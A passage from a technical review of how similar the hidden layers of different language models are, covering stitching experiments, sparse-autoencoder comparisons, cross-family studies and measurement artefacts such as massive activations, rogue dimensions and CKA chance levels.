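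Brown and colleagues first stitched together small decoders with 3 or 4 layers. Some used GeLU, a common non-linear function, and others used SoLU, which is meant to make neurons easier to interpret. They froze both models and trained only a linear map with a normalisation step between them. At every layer they tried, feeding SoLU states into a GeLU model harmed prediction more than the reverse. Stitching a model to an identical copy of itself harmed prediction less than either mixed pairing, so difficulty in training the map can't be the whole cause of the harm.

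They conjecture that SoLU reduces the capacity of the hidden layers, and suggest a possible analogy with earlier work that stitched image networks of different widths. If the analogy holds, a small language model may be able to use a large one's hidden states better than the large one can use the small one's. CKA gives the same score in both directions, so it would not detect this asymmetry.

The second experiment used BERT models from McCoy and colleagues (2020), who had fine-tuned one pretrained BERT 100 times on MNLI, varying only the classifier's starting weights and the random batches. The models were about equally accurate on MNLI but differed widely on a test designed to catch models that judge sentence pairs by their shared words, because some had learned to use syntax and others relied on word overlap.

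Brown and colleagues stitched together pairs of models drawn from the ten best and ten worst on this test, feeding the output of one model's earlier layers directly into another's later layers, with no map between them. Stitching at early layers barely reduced accuracy. Beyond about 75% of the depth, stitching a syntax model to a word-overlap model reduced accuracy significantly, while stitching two models of the same kind still had almost no effect. CKA separated the two groups over the same range of layers.

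In these models, a difference between late layers corresponds to a difference in behaviour. But direct stitching only works because all 100 models came from one pretraining run, so their hidden states share coordinates. Pythia models of different sizes were trained separately and don't share coordinates, and most also differ in hidden-state width.

### Gemma 2 through sparse autoencoders

Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Convergence*, compared the 2- and 9-billion versions of Gemma 2 using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's hidden state x from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once:

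x̂ = W′ · σ(W · x + b)

Here σ is a non-linear function, and each column of W′ is the direction that one feature adds to the rebuilt state. Ideally each feature represents a single concept, which individual neurons often don't.

Son and colleagues took their method from Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. It has three steps:

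1. Run both models on the same tokens, and pair features from the two autoencoders whose activations correlate most strongly.
2. Remove pairs that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces and similar tokens.
3. Arrange the features' directions in paired order, and compare the two resulting matrices.

The main score is singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA). It first reduces each matrix to the directions along which its entries vary most. It then finds successive pairs of directions, one from each reduced matrix, that correlate best over the feature pairs, and averages their correlations. A score of 1 means that a linear map can transform one reduced matrix into the other.

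| Layers compared | SVCCA | RSA | Correlation of paired features' activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers of both models | about 0.35 | below 0.08 | among the highest, for layer 2 with layer 2 and layer 6 with layer 6 |
| Middle layers of both models | mostly 0.64 to 0.71, at most 0.73 | mostly 0.15 to 0.20, at most 0.22 | about 0.60 on average |
| Layer 39 of the 9-billion model | about 0.37 on average | below 0.08 | 0.70 with layer 22 of the 2-billion model |

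The values 0.60 and 0.70 in the last column were measured before the filtering in step 2. Random pairings of features had an average SVCCA between 0.005 and 0.034, so even the low scores are well above chance. The best match was between layer 14 of the smaller model and layer 19 of the larger one, both near the middle of their models.

The early layers are about as dissimilar as the late ones when measured by SVCCA and RSA. Son and colleagues call layer 39 the last layer of the 9-billion-parameter model, but the developers' report, *Gemma 2* (2024), gives that model 42 layers. At least two more layers therefore follow layer 39, so the low score comes from a layer near the end of the network rather than the final one.

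### How much do the autoencoders contribute?

In some early and late layers, the paired features respond to the same tokens about as consistently as anywhere in the network (last column of the table), although their directions are arranged less similarly. A low SVCCA in these layers therefore doesn't mean that the two models lack common features.

Lan and colleagues also found low scores for early layers in Pythia, when they compared the 70-million and 160-million-parameter versions. Layers 1 to 3 of the smaller model best matched layers 4 to 7 of the larger one, and layer 0 never matched significantly. Brown and colleagues, using CKA on hidden states, found early layers to be highly similar in the same family. This suggests that the low early scores in Gemma 2 come at least partly from the method, though the control is imperfect because the sizes differ.

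One possible reason is that many early features each respond to a single token. If the directions of these features are roughly at right angles, they are all nearly the same distance apart, so they have little geometric structure that two models could share. The models' hidden states could still be similar, because a feature for "cat", for example, would activate on the same inputs in both.

The method also discards most features. Lan and colleagues typically kept about 20% of the feature pairs after filtering, but only 2 to 4% with their own autoencoders, which they had trained on 100 million tokens. They attribute the lower share to the short training. The result therefore depends on the quality of the autoencoders as well as on the models.

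Two of their other comparisons help to interpret the Gemma 2 scores. The original 2-billion-parameter Gemma and its instruction-tuned version scored 0.84 at layer 12, with about half of the pairs kept after filtering. A score of 0.73 between models of very different sizes is not far below this. Llama 3-8B-Instruct and Llama 3.1-8B scored only 0.3 at layer 25 of 32, although they are the same size. The autoencoders for these two models differed in type and number of features, and only 7% of pairs were kept. Low scores in late layers can therefore occur without any difference in size, and the autoencoders may be part of the cause.

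Training two autoencoders on each layer of the same model and comparing them would show how high the score can go at that layer. Without that comparison, the drop at layer 39 is only weak evidence about hidden states. Running CKA directly on the two Gemma models would be a simpler test.

### Late layers settle last, especially in small models

Diehl Martinez and colleagues studied how fast each layer reaches its final form during training in five Pythia models, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, they recorded what each attention and feed-forward part adds to the residual stream and computed the CKA between these additions and those of the same layer at the end of training.

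Early layers settled faster than later ones at every size. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, most later layers also settled early, while in the small models they reached their final state only towards the end of training. After 20% of training, the larger model's average CKA with its final state was 0.8 for feed-forward parts and 0.7 for attention parts, compared with about 0.5 in the two smallest models. The larger model's faster settling fits the finding that outputs of different seeds converge again faster in larger models.

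They also measured how many dimensions each part's output matrix effectively uses. If σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the matrix's singular values, which give its strength along different directions, and pₖ is σₖ divided by their sum, then

effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ)

The effective rank equals the number of directions if all are equally strong, and 1 if a single direction dominates. Diehl Martinez and colleagues divided it by the number of available dimensions to compare models of different sizes. In small models, this share tended to fall in the later layers during training, while in large models it stabilised early. Layers that used a larger share of their dimensions generally settled sooner, but this is only a correlation, and it was weak for the feed-forward matrices of the larger models.

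These findings give a reason to expect the late layers of a small and a large model to differ, because the small model's late layers take longer to settle and use a smaller share of their dimensions. But every comparison is between a model and a later checkpoint of the same model. Models of two sizes could both settle early into different states, or settle at different speeds into similar ones. The findings also cover only what one block adds to the hidden state, which is only part of that state.

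### Models that learned from a larger one

Similarity between sizes is less informative if the models learned from a common source. The developers of Gemma 2 trained the 27-billion version from scratch but used distillation for the 2- and 9-billion versions. In distillation, a small model (the student, S) learns to reproduce the probabilities of a larger one (the teacher, T). For each context, training minimises

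−Σ P_T(token) · log P_S(token)

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. If the teacher gives "mat" 80% and "rug" 20%, the student learns to do the same, whichever word actually came next in the text. Both Gemma models in the study by Son and colleagues learned in this way, so part of their similarity may be inherited.

This formula involves only output probabilities and places no direct constraint on hidden states. If anything, it might make late layers more alike, since they are closest to the output, yet SVCCA was still low at layer 39. *Gemma 2* also compares two versions of a 2-billion-parameter model, each trained on 500 billion tokens, one from scratch and one with distillation. The average benchmark score was 60.3 from scratch and 67.7 with distillation. Comparing each version with the teacher, layer by layer, would show how much similarity distillation adds.

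Models with shared ancestry don't always have a high CKA. *Symmetric Divergence and Normalized Similarity* (2026), which proposes a rival measure based on topology, reports a surprisingly low CKA between a distilled model and its parent family, Qwen2.5. For Llama models, CKA scores were so uniformly high that they were of little use for identifying family structure.

Pruning, which makes a small model by removing parts of a larger trained one, would create an even closer link, because the small model starts with some of the large one's weights. Pruning and learning from a larger model could both help explain why the last layers of Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B are highly similar. Pythia is a better test of the effect of size alone, because each Pythia model learned directly from text rather than from a larger model.

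## Do final layers differ most between model families?

Two models from different families usually differ in tokenizer, training text, architecture and random seed, and often in size. Comparing Llama with Gemma therefore can't show which of these causes a difference in their final layers. Such comparisons can still test whether a pattern holds across the variety of models researchers study.

The claim that early layers are more alike than late ones comes from a 2020 comparison of model families. Newer results conflict with it and with one another. The largest comparison found about the same similarity at every depth. In another, whether similarity rose or fell with depth depended on the measure. In a small test of models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, similarity was highest in late layers but dropped sharply in the last few.

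### Where the claim comes from

*Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (Wu, Belinkov and colleagues, 2020) compared ten models: three versions of ELMo, the original GPT, two sizes of GPT-2, two of BERT and two of XLNet. Two of the ELMo versions are recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and carry a summary forward instead of using attention. The training tasks differed too. XLNet predicts tokens in a shuffled order, and ELMo predicts words forwards and backwards.

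The inputs were the words of the Penn Treebank development set, part of a standard collection of annotated English sentences. When a tokenizer split a word into pieces, Wu and colleagues used the vector for the last piece, so each word gave one row in each of the matrices X and Y, whichever tokenizer a model used.

Wu and colleagues found that, under linear CKA, the lower layers of different architectures were more similar than the higher ones. They suggest this is because lower layers are closer to the input, and every model receives the same words. Their design favours this result, because when each row is a word, two layers that represent little more than the word's identity will score well. They also describe only a general trend from lower to higher layers, and don't single out the last layer as the least similar.

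Layers at the same relative depth tended to match, most clearly between the 12 layers of BERT-base and the 24 of BERT-large. XLNet was an exception, because its lower layers resembled the higher layers of BERT. Wu and colleagues suspect that XLNet's shuffled training task caused this. Comparing XLNet and BERT only at equal relative depth would therefore make them look less alike than they are.

Individual neurons matched poorly between models, even where CKA was fairly high. For each neuron in one layer, Wu and colleagues found the neuron in another layer whose activations correlated with it most, and averaged these correlations. The average was high between layers of one model and low between models. CKA can be high even when individual neurons match poorly. Suppose two neurons in model A carry independent values x and y with equal variance, and two neurons in model B carry (x + y)/√2 and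 (x − y)/√2. No neuron in B has a correlation above 0.71 with a neuron in A, but the two spaces differ only by a rotation and a reflection, so their CKA is 1. Attention heads showed the opposite pattern. Different models had pairs of individual heads that behaved alike, but their full sets of heads differed.

One of the ELMo versions is a transformer trained on ELMo's task, which helps separate the effect of the task from that of the architecture. Its layers resembled those of the other ELMo models, and resembled GPT's more than BERT's or XLNet's. Wu and colleagues conclude that the training task considerably affects similarity. They also cite a 2019 finding by Voita and colleagues that changing the training task made models differ more than changing the random starting weights did. However, the families were also trained on different texts, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge they could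 not control for.

Wu and colleagues also compared untrained models. Even with random weights, GPT-2 models resembled one another more than they resembled XLNet models, so part of the family resemblance comes from architecture alone. Trained and untrained models mostly had low similarity, except that the bottom layers of trained models resembled many layers of untrained ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that an untrained model may pass its input upwards without meaningfully processing it. If so, some of what different families share in their lower layers is the input itself rather than anything they learned.

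### Does similarity decline with depth in newer models?

Wolfram and Schein contrast their results with this finding. Their 24 models all predict the next token and came from Google, Meta, Mistral, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. For each layer of one model, they found the layer of the other model with the highest mutual k-NN score, and plotted that score against depth. The scores varied little, with middle layers matched about as closely as early and late ones.

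In their ice-climbing example, two layers near the end of the network, layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B (out of 32) and layer 40 of Gemma-2-9B (out of 42), shared 6 of the text's 10 nearest neighbours. Llama's layer 10 and Gemma's layer 20 shared 7. None of Llama's ten neighbours at layer 30 were among its neighbours at layer 10, so the late agreement was not simply left over from the earlier layers.

Wolfram and Schein also tested whether the bright diagonal in their heatmaps could have arisen by chance. Neighbouring cells in a heatmap are not independent, because each transformer block only adds to the residual stream. They therefore cut every heatmap into squares of 5 by 5 cells and built 100,000 scrambled heatmaps from randomly drawn squares, which keeps the similarity between neighbouring cells but destroys the diagonal. In every pair of models, the cells near the real diagonal stood out more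 than chance would explain (p ≤ 0.005).

The diagonal was weaker in the late layers because those layers tend to resemble one another. In the comparison of Llama-3.1-70B (80 layers) with Mistral-7B (32 layers), early layers corresponded almost one to one, many middle layers of the larger model corresponded to a few in the smaller one, and the late layers were all fairly similar.

If one model's last layer were unlike every layer of the other model, its best score would be low and the curve would drop at the end. The flat curve is therefore evidence against a general collapse in similarity at the last layer, at least for nearest neighbours. But the curve would also be flat if the two last layers matched each other somewhat worse than each matched a slightly earlier layer of the other model.

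The result also depends on the inputs. When Wolfram and Schein used 2,048 strings of random characters, different models were similar in their early and late layers but not in their middle layers. The early and late layers grouped strings by their last few characters, so strings ending in "Uc" were neighbours. Late layers can therefore be highly similar because of a superficial property of the text. The late layers of Gemma-2-9B and its instruction-tuned version were similar on web text but much less similar on prompts that contained instructions.

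Wu and Khosla reached a different result again. Their main analyses use the penultimate layer, but they repeated several of them across the whole network and found that similarity under RSA declined overall with depth, which agrees with the 2020 study. This held for varied sentences and for groups of sentences that shared a meaning, a grammatical form, a relation between changing entities, a discourse context or a task.

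Under Procrustes alignment and linear predictivity, similarity started high and declined only for sentences that shared a meaning, a relation or a task. It rose through the middle layers for sentences with the same grammatical form, and rose less for sentences with the same discourse context and for the varied sentences. On a separate set of human-written sentences, similarity peaked in the middle of the network.

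For the same varied sentences, similarity between the same models fell with depth under one measure but rose through the middle layers under two others, so a decline with depth depends partly on the measure used.

Part of the decline may also come from comparing models that need different information in their late layers. Wu and Khosla's 16 models include eight encoders and eight decoders, so 64 of the 120 pairs combine one of each. Encoders and decoders use their last hidden states to predict different tokens. The 2020 study also mixed training tasks, whereas Wolfram and Schein's models all had the same task and showed no decline. Plotting the curves separately for pairs of decoders would test this explanation. The studies also took their vectors from different token positions.

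Models can have a lower RSA score without agreeing less about meaning. Wu and Khosla gave one model a sentence such as "Nobody is riding the bicycle on one wheel" and the other "A person is riding the bicycle on one wheel". This mismatch reduced RSA from 0.43 to 0.18 at the penultimate layer. The reduction was smallest in the first layer, grew through the middle of the network and shrank again towards the output. So more of the agreement in the middle layers depends on what the sentence asserts.

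### How similar are the last layers themselves?

These comparisons concern trends over many layers. In *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models*, Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues (2023) looked only at the last layer before the output head. They compared 11 base models with about 7 billion parameters each, including Llama, Falcon, Pythia, OPT and GPT-J, using the hidden state at the final token of each prompt. The prompts came from Winogrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, and HumanEval, a set of programming problems. For the programming problems, they added two versions of CodeLlama.

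Some models had last layers clearly unlike the others. On Winogrande, StableLM Alpha was relatively dissimilar to every other model. Falcon stood out under Procrustes alignment and a measure of shared nearest neighbours, but much less under two measures based on cosine similarity, where GPT-J and OPT looked more unusual.

Klabunde and colleagues then compared how the measures ranked the pairs of models. The average rank correlation between measures was 0.35 on Winogrande and 0.65 on HumanEval, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The average correlation between rankings on the two sets of prompts was only 0.34. The relative similarity of two families' last layers can therefore depend on the task.

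The prompts may have contributed to the low agreement on Winogrande. Every prompt ended with "Answer: Option", so a model that follows the format should continue with "1" or "2". If the last layer mainly represents the next token, the hidden states may vary little between prompts, and small differences can decide the ranking. There were also fewer prompts than dimensions, and Klabunde and colleagues warn that Procrustes alignment can then overfit and overstate similarity.

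They did not measure other layers, so their results can't show that last layers are the least similar. That requires scores at several depths. The clearest drop in similarity at the end comes from an informal, unreviewed test by a newcomer to the field in 2026. For each of five pairs drawn from six models, the test computed debiased CKA between nine evenly spaced layers of one model and nine of the other, on 10,000 text samples.

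| Pair | Highest CKA | Mean over all 81 layer pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B and Pythia-1.4B | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.222 | 0.112 |
| Llama-3.2-3B and Pythia-2.8B | 0.181 | 0.052 |
| Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-2B | 0.184 | 0.100 |
| Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B | 0.914 | 0.605 |

Between families, similarity scores peaked in the late layers and dropped sharply in the last few. For example, the best match between Gemma and Qwen was Gemma's layer 18 with Qwen's layer 23, roughly 70% and 80% of the way through their networks. This contradicts the claim that early layers are the most alike, but supports the idea that something changes near the output. One proposed reason for the drop is that the last few layers prepare each model's hidden state for its own output head.

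By contrast, the last layers of the two Llama models had a CKA of 0.886, close to the pair's highest score, so CKA is not always low in final layers. But the two models share a tokenizer, and their common ancestry may add to the similarity, so the pair is weak evidence of how similar unrelated models are.

The scores between families were low but not due to chance, since none of 500 random reshufflings of the inputs produced scores as high as the real ones. But with nine layers per model, "the last few" layers are only two or three measured points, and the scores fall from a peak of about 0.2. Four pairs of small models are also limited evidence for a general claim.

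### A split at the "decision" layer

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026), a study of reasoning problems, reports much higher scores and a much larger fall. Usama and Chang compared 14 instruction-tuned models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 800 problems drawn equally from four benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics), ARC-Challenge (science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and HellaSwag (everyday situations). For each pair of models, they computed linear CKA on the hidden states at the last token of the prompt.

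They divided each model's layers into two stages in the following way:

1. Record the hidden state h at every layer for every problem, and note whether the model's answer was right.
2. At each layer, train a probe to predict from h whether the answer will be right. The probe is a logistic regression, with learned weights w and a constant b:

   p(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

3. Find the first layer at which the probe does better than chance. This is the "decision" layer.
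4. Compute CKA separately for the layers before and after that point.

The average over all 91 pairs was 0.875 before the decision layer and 0.274 after it. In 89 of the pairs, the two values differed by more than 0.40. The average difference was 0.60, or 0.52 when the prompts asked the models to reason step by step.

The method cannot show that a model decides on its answer at the "decision" layer, because a probe may predict success long before the answer is fixed. If a model is good at science questions and bad at mathematics, for instance, a probe can predict success just by recognising which benchmark a problem comes from. The split also depends on what counts as chance. The weakest model answered 24.5% of the problems correctly, so a probe that always predicts a wrong answer would be right 75.5% of the time and would pass a 50% threshold at the first layer.

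Drawing the problems from four benchmarks may also raise the CKA scores. If both models placed the problems in four tight, equally spaced clusters, one per benchmark, their CKA would be close to 1 even if they arranged the problems within each cluster in unrelated ways. This could help explain why the scores are so much higher than the 0.2 between small models on ordinary text. The debiased formula used in the small-model test and the difference in models could also contribute.

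### Can 0.274 and 0.917 both be right?

Usama and Chang also report a CKA of 0.000 for the embedding layer, 0.944 for the middle layers and 0.917 for "deep layers". They don't define "deep layers" or explain how the 0.917 fits with the 0.274 after the decision layer.

If the lower score is an average over layers, the two groups can overlap only to a limited extent. Because CKA can't be negative, at most 0.274/0.917, or about 30%, of the layers after the decision point could score 0.917, and only if the rest scored 0. Most of the "deep layers" would have to come before the decision layer, or the layers after them would have to score close to zero.

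Both figures could be right if the decision layer comes very late and only the last few layers differ strongly. That would fit the sharp fall in the small test, and Usama and Chang write that the transition occurs in a narrow band of layers. But a probe that can use the differences between four benchmarks should beat chance well before the end of the network, and then the decision layer would come early.

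The figures could also come from different pairings of layers. Each model has its own decision layer, so a stage may cover the last half of one model and the last quarter of another. Matching layers from stages of unequal length would lower the score, since layers at different relative depths tend to be less similar. Usama and Chang do not describe how they paired the layers within a stage. A curve of CKA against depth for all 91 pairs would settle this, and their public code should make it possible to compute one. Until then, 0.274 is not a reliable estimate of the similarity between final layers.

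Usama and Chang also compared hard and easy problems. The average CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most 4 of the 14 models solved and 0.830 on those that at least 10 solved. The difference was absent in roughly the first 40% of the network and largest near the end, where it reached 0.189 at layer 18 on a scale of 20. The overall difference was similar when they added two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters.

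The difference also appeared within science questions (0.110) and questions about misconceptions (0.084), so a different mix of benchmarks among the hard and easy problems can't explain all of it. It was negligible for everyday situations and reversed for mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that attention spreads more evenly over the text of a hard problem, so that different models gather similar information from it. They found a correlation consistent with this but did not test it by intervening on attention. In practice, the late layers of two families will look less alike on easy science questions than on hard ones.

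### Late layers, or only the last few?

Suppose that five layers of two models, from first to last, have similarity scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and that two other models have scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5. In both pairs, the last layer is the least similar and the second half of the network scores lower than the first, but similarity falls gradually only in the first pair. A researcher who studies the fourth layer in the second pair has no special reason to worry about differences between the models.

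People often use studies that support one of these patterns as evidence for the other. The 2020 study and Wu and Khosla's RSA results support a gradual decline, and both include models trained on different tasks. The small CKA test, which includes only next-token models, supports a sudden drop. Usama and Chang report a large drop, but its location is unclear. Wolfram and Schein's flat scores count against a gradual decline among next-token models and, if similarity is judged by nearest neighbours, against a collapse at the end.

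The evidence for a general decline is therefore weakest for decoders that predict the next token, the kind of model now most widely used. A drop in only the last few layers remains plausible for these models, but little data supports it.

| Study | Models | Measure | Most similar depth | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 10, including ELMo, BERT, GPT-2 and XLNet | linear CKA and others, word by word | lower layers | higher layers less similar, with no separate result for the last |
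| Klabunde and colleagues | 11 of about 7 billion parameters, plus 2 for code | Procrustes, shared neighbours and others | not tested | some models clearly dissimilar, but rankings vary by measure and task |
| Wolfram and Schein | 24 of 1 to 70 billion parameters | mutual k-NN | about equal at all depths | no marked drop in best-match scores |
| Informal test (2026) | 4 pairs from different families, 1 to 3 billion parameters | debiased CKA | late layers, before the last few | sharp drop |
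| Usama and Chang | 14 of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters | linear CKA | middle layers (0.944) | unclear: 0.274 after the decision layer, 0.917 for "deep layers" |
| Wu and Khosla | 16 encoders and decoders | RSA | early layers for most inputs | overall decline with depth, with no separate figure for the last |
| Wu and Khosla | the same | Procrustes and linear predictivity | early or middle layers, depending on the sentences | no separate figure |

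## Can the measurement itself produce the difference?

A similarity score can fall towards the end of a network even when two models agree there as much as anywhere else, and it can stay high where they agree on very little. A few coordinates with very large values can cause this, as can the exact point at which code reads the last hidden state or a chance level that changes from layer to layer. Most layer-by-layer comparisons rely on one measure and correct for few of these effects, so it is unclear how much of the reported difference these effects explain.

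### One coordinate can decide the score

Linear CKA weights each direction by its variance, and a hypothetical example shows how much this can affect the score. Two models have 100 dimensions each, their coordinates vary independently of one another, and there are enough inputs to make sampling error negligible.

In the first case, every coordinate of model A has variance 1, and model B is an exact copy of A except that one coordinate is ten times as large. CKA can use covariances in place of the raw matrix products:

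- ‖cov(X, Y)‖² = 10² + 99 = 199
- ‖cov(X)‖ = √100 = 10
- ‖cov(Y)‖ = √(100² + 99) ≈ 100.5

CKA = 199 / (10 × 100.5) ≈ 0.20

A linear map turns A into B without any error, yet the score suggests that the models have little in common.

In the second case, two models share one coordinate with a standard deviation of 10. Their other 99 coordinates have a standard deviation of 1 and are unrelated.

CKA = 100² / (100² + 99) = 10,000 / 10,099 ≈ 0.99

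The score is almost perfect, but a linear map from one model to the other can predict only the shared coordinate, which accounts for 100 of the other model's total variance of 199, or about half.

| Measure | Stretched copy | One shared coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| Linear CKA after dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Squared Procrustes distance, both matrices scaled to norm 1 (0 is a perfect match) | 0.45 | 0.995 |
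| Variance that a linear map explains | 100% | 50% |

CKA ranks the two cases in the opposite order from Procrustes alignment and linear predictivity. Standardising the coordinates (dividing each by its standard deviation) reverses CKA's ranking. Standardising would change much less if the large direction were spread over many coordinates instead of lying along one.

Stretching of this kind need not affect a network's behaviour. Usama and Chang cite Davari and colleagues (2022) for the general point that such harmless changes alter CKA scores.

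### Giant values that fade near the output

Trained language models do have coordinates like these. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked for massive activations, which are single numbers in a hidden state that exceed 100 and are roughly 1,000 times the median or more. In Llama-2-7B the largest was about 2,600, against a median of 0.2. They occurred in only two of the model's roughly 4,000 coordinates, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. They appeared abruptly at layer 2, stayed nearly constant until layer 30 of 32, and then shrank. In the other models, massive activations also emerged in the early layers and diminished in the last few.

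They appear at different tokens in different models. In GPT-2 and Llama-2-13B, they appear only at the first token. In Mistral-7B and Falcon-40B, they also appear at punctuation marks and at some words with little meaning, such as "and".

The values hardly depend on the text. When Sun and colleagues set four of them to zero in Llama-2-7B, average accuracy on five tasks fell from 69% to 37%, but replacing them with their averages changed almost nothing. The model evidently uses them as constants, and attention in later layers concentrates on the tokens that hold them.

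A constant does not distort a similarity score if every input has it. But Brown and colleagues, studying Pythia, treated each token position in sequences of 1,024 tokens as a separate input. In a model with activations like Llama-2-7B's, one coordinate would then be about 2,500 at the first position and close to zero at the other 1,023. That coordinate would have a variance of about 6,100, compared with about 370 for all the others combined. If a second model also had a giant value at its first token, linear CKA between the two would exceed 0.99, regardless of the other coordinates.

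These values shrink in the last few layers, so the score starts to depend on the rest of the hidden state. The score would drop there even if the two models' agreement on the rest was equally poor in every layer.

Giant values can also lower a similarity score. If model A has a giant value only at the first token, and model B has equally large ones at the first token and at one full stop, their CKA would be about 0.5, no matter how well their other coordinates matched.

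Averaging over tokens doesn't remove the effect of very large values. A value of 2,500 at the first token adds 250 to the average of a 10-token sentence and 125 to that of a 20-token sentence, so two models would look similar partly because both averages depend on sentence length. Leaving out the first token helps if no other token has such values. Using only the last token avoids them in GPT-2 and Llama-2-13B, but not always in models that also have them at full stops.

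This is a calculation, not a measurement of the effect on any published comparison, and Pythia's values may be smaller than Llama's. Rerunning the Pythia comparison without the first position would be an easy test.

Newer models still have massive activations. According to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), activations in Gemma-3 can exceed the largest number that the 16-bit format float16 can hold, about 65,500, so the computer records infinity instead. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced massive activations to one coordinate in the input of a particular feed-forward part. When that coordinate passes a threshold, the output reduces to a mixture of a few columns of the second weight matrix, and those columns already contain the giant values. The coordinate's position is fixed within a model but varies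 between models.

### Rogue dimensions in the last layers

Removing the first token still leaves some large coordinates. Sun and colleagues also found 10 coordinates in Llama-2-7B and 25 in Llama-2-13B that were large at many tokens, and none of these were the ones that hold massive activations.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured how much such coordinates influence similarity within a model. They took 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia and computed the cosine similarity of each pair at every layer of four models with 768 dimensions. Then they removed the coordinate that contributed most, or the top three, and recomputed the similarities. The table gives r², the share of the variation in the original similarities that the new ones explain.

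| Model | Embedding layer, one removed | Last layer, one removed | Last layer, three removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.999 | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT | 0.999 | 0.213 | 0.214 |
| RoBERTa | 0.810 | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| XLNet | 0.999 | 0.028 | 0.024 |

The choice of measurement hardly matters in the embedding layer, but in the last layer of XLNet, one coordinate out of 768 almost entirely determines which tokens count as similar. Timkey and van Schijndel call such coordinates rogue dimensions, and they reached similar conclusions with Euclidean distance.

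The rogue dimensions matter much less to the models' predictions. Setting them to zero in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet barely changed the next-token probabilities. In BERT the mismatch was smaller. The values of these dimensions were closely tied to full stops and to the first position in the text, which are not what researchers usually want to compare.

The rogue dimensions also made late layers seem to represent meaning badly. Earlier studies had found that cosine similarity in the last layers of these models hardly correlated with people's ratings of how similar two words are. After Timkey and van Schijndel standardised each coordinate, late layers matched the ratings about as well as middle layers did, and sometimes better. Subtracting the mean was enough in most cases, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions also have exceptionally high variance.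 Linear CKA subtracts the mean but doesn't standardise each coordinate, so the rogue dimensions can still distort its results in those layers.

All of these results concern similarity within one model. When two models are compared, rogue dimensions will make the similarity score too high if they respond to full stops in both models, as with the shared coordinate above, and too low if they respond to different things or exist in only one model. Because these dimensions are strongest in late layers, they can distort the shape of a curve of similarity over depth as well as its height.

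### Where the code reads the last hidden state

Some of the change at the very end may come from the software. If the code returns each earlier hidden state as it leaves its block but returns the last one after the final normalisation, the last point on the curve also includes the effect of that normalisation.

The final normalisation can change CKA a lot. Suppose that in each of the two models that share one coordinate with a standard deviation of 10, the final normalisation multiplies that coordinate by a learned factor of 0.1. If we ignore the division by the vector's length, CKA falls from 0.99 before normalisation to 0.01 after it, although neither model has gained or lost any information.

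Researchers can check whether the last returned state is already normalised by multiplying it by the output head. If the result equals the model's logits, it is. To plot a fair curve across layers, they need either the raw output of every block or the same kind of normalisation at each one.

### Scores that chance alone produces

Two sets of random vectors have nothing in common, yet the plain CKA formula gives them a score above zero. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show why. For two unrelated models whose coordinates all have variance 1, the expected size of the cross-covariance is

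expected ‖cov(X, Y)‖² = d_X · d_Y / (n − 1)

where d_X and d_Y are the numbers of dimensions and n is the number of inputs. Each entry of the matrix is close to zero, but there are so many entries that their squares add up. If both models have d dimensions, dividing by the norms of their own covariances gives a chance level of roughly d / (n + d). With 4,000 dimensions and 800 inputs, that is about 0.83. With 100,000 inputs it is about 0.04.

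Real hidden states usually have a lower chance level than this, because their variance is concentrated in fewer directions, but the measurement can still produce a difference. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, compared a random matrix of 1,024 inputs and 1,024 dimensions with random matrices of 10 to 250,000 dimensions. Plain CKA depended strongly on the number of dimensions, whereas debiased CKA stayed at zero.

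More data doesn't always make plain CKA accurate. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) shows that if the numbers of inputs and dimensions increase in proportion, the estimate can stay a fixed distance from the true value. The debiased formula corrects for having few inputs but not for having recorded only some of a network's features, as Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*. This matters most in neuroscience, where an electrode picks up a small sample of neurons. Studies of language models normally record the whole hidden state.

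The CKA expected by chance can vary between layers of the same pair of models, even when the width stays the same. With about 100 inputs and 100 equally variable dimensions, two unrelated models have an expected CKA of about 0.50. If one coordinate in each model has a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1, the expected score is only about 0.04. Plain CKA can therefore drop by almost half a point when a layer's variance becomes concentrated in a few directions, with no change in how well the models agree.

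Gröger and colleagues propose a correction that works for any measure:

1. Compute the score s for the two models.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, so that its vector for "cat" may now be paired with the other model's vector for "tax", and compute the score again. Repeat this, for example, 200 times.
3. Find the threshold τ that only about 5% of these scores exceed.
4. Rescale the original score: calibrated s = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

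A raw score of 0.80 with a threshold of 0.70 becomes 0.33. Because shuffling doesn't change a layer's variances, the threshold adapts to each layer.

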